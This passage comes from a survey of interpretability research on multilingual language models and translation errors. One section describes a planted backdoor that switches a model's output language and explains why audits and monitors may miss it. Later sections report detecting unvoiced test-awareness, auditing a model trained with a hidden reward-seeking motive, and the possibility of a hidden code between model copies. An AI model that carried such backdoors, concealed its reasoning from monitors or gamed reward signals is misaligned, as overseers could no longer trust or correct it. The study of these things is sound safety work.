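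This supports the view of Wendler and colleagues that the middle layers work with concepts rather than English words. The evidence comes from changing the output, which the logit lens cannot do. But averaging across languages keeps only what they have in common. An average of the states for the French *tu*, the English *you* and their counterparts in other languages could lose the information that *tu* is informal and still produce a pronoun in the right person. Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts and left out words such as *Waldeinsamkeit*, German for the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. They accept that concept and language may be entangled in subtler ways.

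### Shared concepts during training

A model might start with a separate set of concepts for each language and merge them later. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) looked for such a stage in EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages, using 26 versions saved at different points in its training. They patched averaged states for one noun into the translation of another. For example, they prompted the model to translate the Estonian *seelik* (skirt) into French and patched in states from translations of *mill* between other languages. If the patch worked, the model would output *moulin*. They tested 256 pairs of concepts and required the whole word to be right, because words such as *organ* and *organizer* can begin with the same token.

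For most language pairs, the patched model produced the right word at least about as often as in ordinary translation, even early in training. When the output was English, states taken from copying English words worked best at first. For Chinese and Russian output, states averaged over other languages worked as well or better throughout training. Körner and colleagues conclude that concepts specific to one language did not develop long before shared ones. However, the 26 versions span four trillion tokens of training, so a short initial stage of language-specific concepts could have occurred between two of them.

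Native speakers also read the outputs, which showed that some of the gain from averaging comes from removing ambiguity. The French *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without a patch the model wrote *avocado*, and with a patch it wrote *attorney*, the expected answer. Most other languages have separate words for the two, so the state averaged across them contains only the lawyer meaning. Similarly, the model copied the French *tour* unchanged into English until a patch led it to write *tower*. In neither case did the patch make the model better at translating the French. The finding that an averaged state still identifies a concept holds, but the rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than Dumas and colleagues took it to be.

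The errors from patching were more often near misses, such as *dress* for *skirt* or *drink* for *liquor*, than plainly wrong translations. Patching also did worse than ordinary translation for the rarest French and Spanish words. All the test words were nouns, so the result may not hold for pronouns and other words whose meanings languages divide up differently. The experiments covered larger models only in a supplementary check.

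### From single words to whole sentences

Interventions are harder to interpret when the model translates a whole sentence, because the state that determines the first word may have little to do with the tenth. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) tested which attention heads, the operations that run in parallel within each attention layer, matter for translating sentences. They studied models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families in 20 translation directions, all to or from English, with the other languages ranging from French to Wolof.

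Their intact prompts contained five sentences with correct translations, followed by a new sentence. They also made two kinds of damaged prompt. One kept the translations correct but wrote them in a mixture of languages, which hid the target language. The other kept the target language but replaced each translation with an unrelated sentence, which hid the fact that the task was translation. They then ran a damaged prompt, replaced the output of one head with its average output on intact prompts, and measured

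Δ = log *p*(correct token, with the replacement) − log *p*(correct token, without it)

If the replacement raises the probability of the correct token from 0.02 to 0.2, Δ is log 10, or 2.3. They measured Δ at the token where the predictions from the intact and damaged prompts differed most.

Fewer than 1% of the heads stood out in either test, and mostly the same heads stood out in all 20 directions. The heads that restored the target language ("language heads") were largely different from those that restored the meaning ("translation heads"). The top 5% of each kind had a Jaccard index of 0.13 (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either).

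To test whether these heads were enough to produce a translation, they gave Gemma 3 12B a sentence with no instruction and no target language, and added the average outputs of about 1% of each kind of head. The model translated about as well as it did when told what to do. Adding only one kind gave poor results. They also left the instruction in and set heads to zero:

| Heads set to zero (1% of all heads) | From English | Into English |
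|---|---|---|
| Language heads | The model mixes several languages in one sentence, and quality collapses | The model still writes English, and quality declines gradually |
| Translation heads | The model repeats the source or translates badly, and quality declines more gradually | The model still writes English, and quality collapses |

The model still wrote English no matter which heads were removed, so it seems to need its language heads mainly to write other languages. Translation-head outputs from one language pair also worked in another, except when Wolof was involved, which these models write badly. These results extend the separation of language from meaning to whole sentences. But the target language and the idea of translating are properties of the task, and none of these experiments isolates the state needed to preserve a *not* when translating a particular sentence.

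The language heads carry more than a grammatical setting. Lasnier and colleagues passed the average output of the top language head in Gemma 3 4B through the model's output layer, as the logit lens does. The highest-scoring tokens included *Québec* for French, *Tanzania* and *Kenya* for Swahili, and *Brazil* and *soccer* for Portuguese.

Which heads count as important also depends on the test. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues ranked heads in Llama 2 7B by their effect on translating single words from English into Chinese. In the new experiment, four of their top five were language heads, but the one they ranked first had almost no effect. An auditor who treated either list as complete would miss some important heads.

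Using the first token of the translation identified much the same heads as the more elaborate method of choosing a token, at least in the larger models. This is somewhat reassuring for experiments on single words, which usually rely on only the first token.

### Language defaults and content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used whole sentences to find out when content and language each take effect. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example from Hindi into English but not from Kashmiri into English. They copied the state at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful run, one layer at a time. For comparison, they repeated the patch with the state from a different sentence and with the average state over many sentences. If all three patches produce the same effect, that effect cannot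 depend on what the sentence says.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, three things happened in order:

1. At layers 15 and 16, copying a state from a translation into English switched the output to English, whichever sentence the state came from. On chrF++, a 0-to-100 score based on matching letters and words, the gain over the unpatched run jumped from 8.0 to 28.5 for the same sentence and from 7.8 to 28.5 for a different one.
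2. At layer 17, the sentence began to matter. Where both runs were translating into the same language, a state from the same sentence raised the score by 1.8 points and one from a different sentence lowered it by 2.4.
3. Switches to languages other than English mostly came at layers 22 to 24, and many never came. Only 12% of outputs switched between Swedish and Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian.

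A multiple-choice reading test showed content arriving at the same layer. Accuracy with a state copied from the same question rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a state from another question stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B went through the same stages at other depths, though Llama did so more gradually.

Dumas and colleagues switched Chinese to Italian before the concept arrived, which is hard to reconcile with every output language except English being determined late. The two experiments used different models, and one used common single words while the other used sentences that were difficult for the models. In a study of factual questions that Dumas and colleagues cite, Fierro and colleagues found that the concept and the language arrived in the opposite order. The order therefore seems to depend on the task, so an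 auditor could not assume that content is always in place by a certain layer.

The result bears on the dispute over whether models work in English. The early switch carries an instruction to write English but no information about the sentence, whereas a hidden pivot through English words would also have to carry the sentence's content. The patches that caused the switch all came from translations into English, so they do not show that a translation into Khmer passes through English. They fit a model that writes English by default, which is also what the model did when Lasnier and colleagues removed language heads.

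### Readable features and effective states

Qian and Scherrer also tested whether a person could have read the signals that worked. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally stands for one thing, such as French text.

At layers 24 and 25, features captured 91% to 95% of the difference between closely related target languages. But copying the entire state at the end of the prompt switched only 6% to 7% of the outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without a patch. A probe would easily have found the language difference in that state, even though changing it had little effect on the output.

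The switch to English showed the opposite pattern. Copying whole states produced English in 76% to 97% of outputs. The researchers then added and removed three to seven features per layer that they had checked by hand for a connection with the languages. The share of English outputs stayed between 0% and 5%, the same as without any intervention. Someone monitoring only those features would have missed the signal that determined the language. A better dictionary might contain the missing feature, and the autoencoders for the other two models were too inaccurate to settle the question.

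A patch that doesn't change the output is also weak evidence that a component is unused. Suppose a model writes French whenever its heads contribute more than 1 to a "French" total, and two heads contribute 2 each. Removing either head leaves 2, so the model still writes French. An auditor who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both stops the model from writing French. Qian and Scherrer changed a single state at a single layer in each run, and they warn that a signal with no effect there may be at other positions or spread across several components.

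### Multilingual circuits in Claude

The weights of all these models are public, and most of the models are far smaller than those that companies sell. Anthropic can run such experiments on its own products. In March 2025 it published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers build a graph of the features that lead from a prompt to an answer, then check the graph by suppressing or boosting some of those features. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, summarises the multilingual finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

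Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that these graphs are incomplete. In another part of the study, they boosted features for familiar people and answers until the model named a sport for someone it had no information about. Such experiments required boosts that were large compared with the features' normal values, which they interpret as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. As with "Gran útil", the concern is that a large enough boost can produce an effect that the feature does not have at its normal strength.

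In a later note in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report that English and French versions of a text share more active features the longer the text is. The last sentences of paired paragraphs overlapped more than the first ones, while unrelated sentences overlapped less at the end than at the beginning. Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds up a fuller understanding as it reads. They describe the result as preliminary, and they did not test it with an intervention. If it holds, experiments on isolated words may underestimate how much a model shares between languages.

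### A planted trigger

A model can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. For research, the developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, planted a harmless backdoor through examples in the training data. A fixed phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the phrase acts through separate parts of the model or through those that already handle language.

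They made two lists of ten heads for each language. For the first, they patched between runs with the real phrase and runs with similar but ineffective phrases. For the second, they used no phrase and patched between texts that began in the target language and texts that began in English. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German (Jaccard indices of 0.33 and 0.43). Across the three model sizes, the lists shared between three and six heads (0.18 to 0.43). Two random lists would have an index below 0.01.

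An audit that looks for unusual internal activity may miss the trigger, because much of its effect passes through heads that are also active whenever the model writes German for ordinary reasons. The researchers could detect the trigger phrase earlier, in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, but only by comparing it with phrases that do not trigger the behavior. An auditor who does not know the phrase cannot make that comparison.

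Watching the language heads is more promising, provided that the auditor also knows which language the user asked for, because a signal for German is suspicious only when the user asked for another language. But in the case with the least overlap, seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the ordinary list, so a monitor limited to that list would have missed those seven. Reading the output would also be enough to catch this trigger, because the text is visibly in the wrong language. A trigger that changed a dose or dropped a *not* would be much harder to notice, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

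Disabling the shared heads is not an easy fix. For German, it made the model worse at predicting the correct text, both with the phrase and in ordinary use. For French, it had no clear effect in the two larger models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which makes French a default for these models, much as English is for others. The result could also be explained by backup heads that take over when the shared heads are disabled, and removing ten heads is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

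## Turning internal states into words, and checking the result

Probes, lenses and patches give a label, a list of words or a changed output, which somebody still has to interpret. A more ambitious approach translates the hidden state itself into sentences. Ordinary translation systems learn from sentence pairs, but nobody has a collection of hidden states paired with correct English descriptions, so researchers need another way to check whether a translation is right.

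### Messages between machines

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies networks trained to play cooperative games. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. At every step, each network sends the other a vector of 64 numbers. Training rewards only success in the game, so the networks develop their own code, which the researchers called "neuralese".

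Matching each vector with whatever people say in the same situation would not work well, because people may play differently. A person might announce that they are entering the intersection, while a network might send its coordinates. Andreas and colleagues instead count a vector and a phrase as translations of each other if both lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. This belief is

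β(*z*, *x*ᵦ) = *p*(*x*ₐ | *z*, *x*ᵦ)

where *z* is the message, *x*ₐ is the speaker's situation and *x*ᵦ is what the listener can see. It follows from how often speakers send *z* in each situation. For the phrases, the researchers estimated this from transcripts of people playing the game. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the vector's belief. The divergence adds up *p* × log(*p*/*p*′) over all situations and is zero when the beliefs are identical.

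Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other car is equally likely to be approaching the intersection, in it or past it:

| Message | How often speakers use it in each situation | Listener's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The vector | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| "crossing" | 0.05, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 |
| "ok" | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The divergence is lower for "crossing" (0.12) than for "ok" (0.46), so "crossing" is the better translation. When the network sends this vector, people say "ok" 50% of the time and "crossing" 26% of the time. A system that picked the most frequent phrase would therefore choose "ok", even though a listener learns nothing from it about where the car is.

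Andreas and colleagues prove that, in a simplified game with one message and rewards between 0 and 1, a rational listener who relies on a translation with divergence *D* loses at most √(2*D*) in average reward. For "crossing" this bound is 0.49, almost half the reward range, so the guarantee is weak unless the match is very close.

Andreas and colleagues also considered judging a translation by what the listener does. Suppose the possible shapes are a large hexagon, a small shape with many sides, and a large shape with few sides. The listener must pull a lever for "large" or "small" but understands only the words *many* and *few*. Translating *hexagon* as *many* is accurate but leaves the size open. If it is translated as *few*, the listener always pulls the right lever, but only because they falsely believe the shape is the large one with few sides. Andreas and colleagues chose to match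 beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as work with them.

In the driving game, the gain was small. A simulated human listener saw a translated message and picked which of two situations it came from. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations, 45% for the method that picks the most common phrase, and 77% for messages written by people. The simulated listener agreed with real people on only 77% of these choices. The results were better in a colour-naming game, where the listener did slightly better with translated vectors than with people's own words.

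In these experiments, the researchers can check the translator's output independently because they know where each car was. Andreas and colleagues suggest treating any encoder and decoder as two players in such a game. For a translation network, the speaker's situation would be the source sentence, which is also known. The right answer is much harder to determine when a general language model's hidden state concerns its own plans or its view of the user.

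### Fluent in Klingon, with nobody to check

In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a translation problem in which nobody knows the right answer because nobody speaks both languages. A language model is trained on a great deal of English and Klingon text, but no translations between them. It becomes fluent in each, so it has presumably learned much of what it needs to translate. The problem is how to train it to translate as well as it can and to indicate when it is unsure. For an obscure word, a good answer might be "a small animal, perhaps something like a frog."

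Google's zero-shot translation looks similar, but its developers could score the output against human translations, which don't exist for Klingon. People who rate the model's English cannot read the source, so they can reward only what looks right. Suppose the model could translate *qapla* as either "great success" or "minor success". If raters happen to prefer the more dramatic version, training will favour it whatever the word means.

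Having two models debate the translation in front of a rater does not easily solve this. Many Klingon passages each give a little evidence about *qapla*, but the debaters could use a passage only if they agreed on what the rest of it meant. The models may also be unable to cite their evidence, just as a person who can translate Spanish does not remember every text from which they learned a word. Methods for learning translation without sentence pairs already existed, but they gave the model no way to explain its uncertainty, and Christiano doubted that they made full use of what a model understands.

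Readers suggested other remedies:

- Two models could each write a whole dictionary, and a judge could decide which is more helpful for a random passage. Christiano replied that this would be too expensive to repeat throughout training, and that a person with only a dictionary translates badly.
- The model could complete a sentence such as "Researchers analysed this Klingon phrase and concluded that it means...". At best this predicts what human researchers would conclude, which may be less than the model knows.
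- A second model could score how natural each Klingon translation sounds after the preceding Klingon text. The reader who proposed this said that it would not teach the system to explain itself. A wrong translation can also sound natural.
- Developers could train the model on human ratings for known pairs such as English and Chinese and hope that the habit of translating carefully carries over to Klingon. Without a Klingon speaker, they could not confirm that it had.

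Christiano tentatively proposed training a helper model that explains Klingon phrases to a person, who then predicts the next Klingon word. The helper gets more reward when the person predicts better. The person would later use the same helper to judge translations. One reader pointed out that for a list of fruit, the helper could say that the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", or invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either would produce the right prediction without explaining the text. Another reader thought that false meanings would eventually lead to wrong predictions, but was not sure that this would correct every false meaning. Christiano said that the scheme depends on favouring helpers that really explain the text, and that nobody had a credible way to do this.

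The argument also applies to models that learn things no person knows. If a model predicts that a business plan will make money, based on patterns in more data than anyone could read in a lifetime, a person cannot tell a true explanation of the prediction from one that is only persuasive. People have the same problem when they check descriptions of hidden states.

### Describing a state and rebuilding it

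Anthropic's answer was to have a second model try to recover the hidden state from its description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built this from two modified copies of the language model under study:

1. They run ordinary text through the original model and save a hidden state *h* from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
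2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed instruction to describe a vector, with *h* in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads the description, without seeing the original text, and produces a vector *ĥ*.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a smaller one.

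Both copies first need some supervised training. Without it, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer state in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise short texts by guessing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the summaries.

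The measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's average squared error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean state. Suppose the states (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally common. Always guessing the mean, (2, 2), gives a squared error of 2. If the reconstructor instead produces (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), its squared error is 0.5 and the fraction is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. The real systems reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

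### A good round trip with the wrong words

A perfect reconstruction would not prove that the description is true. If the verbalizer swapped the words "cat" and "tax" and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the reconstruction would still be perfect. The two copies could also hide information in spelling or word order. In early experiments without the supervised stage, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising.

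Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. These tests would not catch the swap of cats and taxes, though, because "levy" could lead the reconstructor to the same wrong meaning as "tax".

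Tests with known answers are better suited to that problem. During training, the descriptions became more informative about things such as a user's gender or occupation on all three Claude models tested. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test.

The descriptions also contain many plain errors. When Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was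 too noisy to use for checking single claims. An auditor can't catch an invented thought by reading the prompt, as they could with an invented quotation.

An intervention can test whether the model uses what a description mentions. Opus 4.6 normally completed the couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Replacing the state with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at another layer.

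The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the new vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that named neither possible answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always answered with an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

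### What auditors found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the five conversations the researchers examined, the descriptions referred to the language of the coming answer long before the model wrote in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The descriptions seemed to show the model treating the user as, for instance, a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. This is the most convincing audit finding because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check independently.

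In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic also used the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The paper reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test that checks whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

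These percentages are the share of runs in which the description of at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned being tested, so they do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In a blackmail scenario, this method found fewer cases than reading the model's answers, because the random tokens often missed the passage where the model stated its suspicion. Comparing the percentages across conditions is more useful. They fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic or pushed the model's states away from those produced by telling it that it was in a test, and rose when they pushed the states toward those.

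In another test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a version of Haiku 3.5. Anthropic had trained this version to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the program that rates its answers, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The auditor had no access to the model's training data. According to Anthropic, it found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

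The auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and its successes do not prove that the descriptions came from the hidden states. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about scoring programs, and it might have recalled this instead of reading it from the state it received. The source hardly matters to an auditor looking for leads, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the model was computing when it suggested the chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer can infer more than a state contains and recommend confirming its claims by other methods.

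The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing every position in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### States that a model can put into words

A verbalizer can describe only what a language model can express. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the parts of Claude's hidden states that can become words from the parts that cannot. They used an improved version of the logit lens. The original logit lens decodes a middle layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose the later layers swap a state's two numbers, so that (0, 3) becomes (3, 0), and the output vectors are (1, 0) for *spider* and (0, 1) for *table*. The logit lens then decodes the middle state (0, 3) as *table*, although that state leads the model toward *spider*.

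The new method, the Jacobian lens, estimates the conversion. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the hidden state affect the final states at that position and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix *J*, and the lens is

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J h*))

where *W* holds the output vectors and "norm" is the usual rescaling before the output layer. In the example, *J* swaps the two numbers back into the right places, and the lens gives *spider*.

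Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens showed *spider* in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the *spider* component of the state with one for *ant*, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The J-space, the part of the state that the lens can read, usually holds about 25 words at a time and never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the states. Yet it had most of the effect on what the model reported. The researchers had the model think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then tried to replace it with another. Changing only the J-space part of the concept put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they changed only the rest,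 which made up about 93% of the variation.

The experiments with foreign-language text are the most relevant to translation. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced *Spanish* with *French* in the J-space. When asked what language a passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. For these tasks, the model was using information about Spanish that the swap had not changed. An auditor who read only the J-space would have concluded that the model was treating the passage as French, even while it continued the text correctly in Spanish.

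In another experiment, the model had to break lines at the right width, which requires tracking the character count. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the J-space. It answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space components at each position across a range of layers, not counting those for words the model was about to write. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and grammar judgements was almost unaffected, but under the heaviest removal, performance on free-answer trivia and translation fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. These results are less tidy than Anthropic's summary, which says that fluent speech, grammar and recalling simple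 facts do not depend on the J-space. Translation seems to need the J-space for part of the work, even though writing grammatical sentences in the target language does not.

The study also adds to the dispute over whether models work in English. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the English word *big* appeared in the middle layers. Swapping the vector labelled *big* for the one labelled *long* changed the Chinese answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long). The model therefore used what the first vector represents, but that could still be a concept rather than an English word.

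The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that are a single token, and it finds almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers. Those layers may contain nothing the model can verbalize, or the lens may fail there. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the work as neuroscientists, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither article independently repeats the main experiments on Claude.

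The small size of the J-space also shows that a description with a high reconstruction score can miss important parts of a state. If the J-space makes up less than 10% of the variation in a state, a description that recovers 80% of that variation could miss the J-space entirely. It could also miss the part that makes a translation model keep the *not* in "Do not take with alcohol". To check, an auditor could delete the *not* from the description, rebuild the state and see whether the *not* also disappears from the translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such edits for a rhyme and a choice of number, but not for a translation.

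## Errors in deployed systems and what an audit can catch

### A greeting and a painkiller

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker because of a Facebook post. He had posted a photo of himself next to a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to the newspaper *Haaretz*, no officer who could read Arabic looked at the post before the arrest. The police released the man after several hours, and Facebook apologised.

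The greeting looks much like an Arabic verb for hurting someone, so the software may have relied on the right word but misread it. In that case, a tool that measures how much the output depends on the source would have shown nothing unusual. Anyone who knew Arabic could have seen the mistake by comparing the two texts.

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) measured such errors more systematically in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, using 647 sentences from 100 sets of instructions. The system translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Errors that could seriously harm a patient appeared in 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones.

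For *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) had native speakers judge 400 translations of common instructions. Of these, 82.5% kept the overall meaning, with rates ranging from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian. In one Armenian translation, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became an instruction to take an anti-tank missile. A patient would notice this error, but not the omission of the word "not" from an instruction.

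Both studies are several years old and cover one company's system, so their percentages are a poor guide to current software. The gap between languages also appears in later measurements.

### How often translations come loose from the source

A hallucination is fluent output detached from the source sentence, and most translation errors are not hallucinations. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators distinguish hallucinations from other errors by asking whether the source word and the output word share a category of meaning, whether they have any semantic connection, and whether there is a reasonable theory of how one led to the other. The translators marked a hallucination only if all three answers were no. By this test, "attack them" would probably count as a mistranslation, because the similar spelling explains it.

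Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) published the broadest early count in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*. They translated Wikipedia text between English and 32 other languages, in both directions, using the M2M-100 family of translation models and SMaLL100, a smaller model derived from the largest M2M-100 model. The table gives the average share of hallucinated translations, with languages grouped by how much training text exists for them.

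| Model | Little text | Medium | Plenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

A few translation directions with very high hallucination rates raise the averages in the first column. The median there was between 1.4% and 2.9% for the M2M models. The smallest M2M model hallucinated in 6.2% of translations out of English and 1.8% of translations into it. Hallucination rates were not consistently higher for medical text than for Wikipedia text. For languages with little training text, the largest model hallucinated in 0.6% of translations of COVID-19 material and 1.0% of translations of Wikipedia text in the same directions.

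SMaLL100 hallucinated much less than its size would suggest. Its decoder has 3 layers instead of 12, and its training gave every language pair equal weight. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that the weaker decoder has to rely more on the encoder's output. However, fewer hallucinations did not always mean better translations.

An automatic detector produced these counts, so they depend on its threshold. The researchers set the threshold for detached output at the lowest 0.02% of scores for translations between well-resourced languages, in line with rates reported in earlier papers, and then discarded doubtful cases. The tiny rates in the last column therefore partly reflect this threshold, but the difference from the first column is far too large for the threshold to explain.

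The figures for language models are much less complete. Guerreiro and colleagues left ChatGPT out of this count because their detector needs a model's internal values, which OpenAI did not release. They tested it separately on English sentences with added misspellings and similar damage. ChatGPT hallucinated in 0.06% of cases for languages with little text, 0.18% for those with a moderate amount and none for the five with the most. It tended to write in the wrong language, add material or fail to translate at all, and most of these failures disappeared when the researchers asked again.

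*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) calls natural hallucinations in translations by large language models very rare. The researchers had to translate huge amounts of text to collect enough examples for training. Further training on those examples cut hallucinations by 96% on average, and by 89% in three languages that the extra training had not covered. These are relative reductions, so an auditor still needs to know how often the model hallucinated before the extra training.

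More recent complaints concern smaller additions. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes output from language models at the translation company Language Weaver. One English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation added North Korea. Of 197 English-Italian segments on which translators had left comments, 22 contained additions, typically only a word or two. The rate in ordinary traffic may be lower than this 11%, because translators may comment mostly on segments with something wrong. The models also date from 2023. The Dutch example still matters for an audit because the sentence is fluent, on topic and otherwise faithful.

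### Judging the output alone

Some failures are obvious from the translation itself. One of the Language Weaver examples repeats the Italian for "wait" more than a hundred times. A simple program can catch such cases by counting how often the most frequent four-word sequence appears in the output and comparing that with the same count for the source.

Readers can't spot a fluent hallucination without seeing the source. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) give the example of a system that translates a remark about a marvellous view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". An auditor with many outputs has a better chance of catching one, because hallucinations can repeat. Vasileva and Sim found this same sentence 104 times among 380 hallucinations from the German-English collection that Dale and colleagues used.

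Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, measured how much seeing the source text helps in detecting translation errors. They altered correct English translations of Sinhala sentences by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites and making similar edits, then trained a classifier to find the altered words. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen bad translation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that saw only the English scored 0.850, and one that also saw the Sinhala scored 0.970.

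The score of 0.850 probably overstates how well the first method works. Software made the errors by editing English, and some edits left awkward wording that a classifier can learn to recognise. A real hallucination, such as the one about friendly staff, has no such wording. Another test in the same paper shows the value of the source more clearly. The classifier flagged 4.5% of correct translations when they were paired with their own source, and all of them when they were paired with the wrong one.

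### Comparing the source with the output

An auditor who has the source and the translation can use a separate network to compare their meaning. LaBSE, a sentence encoder trained on many languages, turns each sentence into a vector, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is the score. Another method uses a classifier trained on XNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in 15 languages, to estimate the probability that each sentence implies the other. The score is the product of the two probabilities. If the source implies the translation with probability 0.9 but the translation implies the source with only 0.2, the score is 0.18, and the gap between the probabilities suggests that the translation left something out.

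These tools don't need access to the translation system, but their own hidden states are also unreadable. They can also perform poorly on languages that were rare in their training data.

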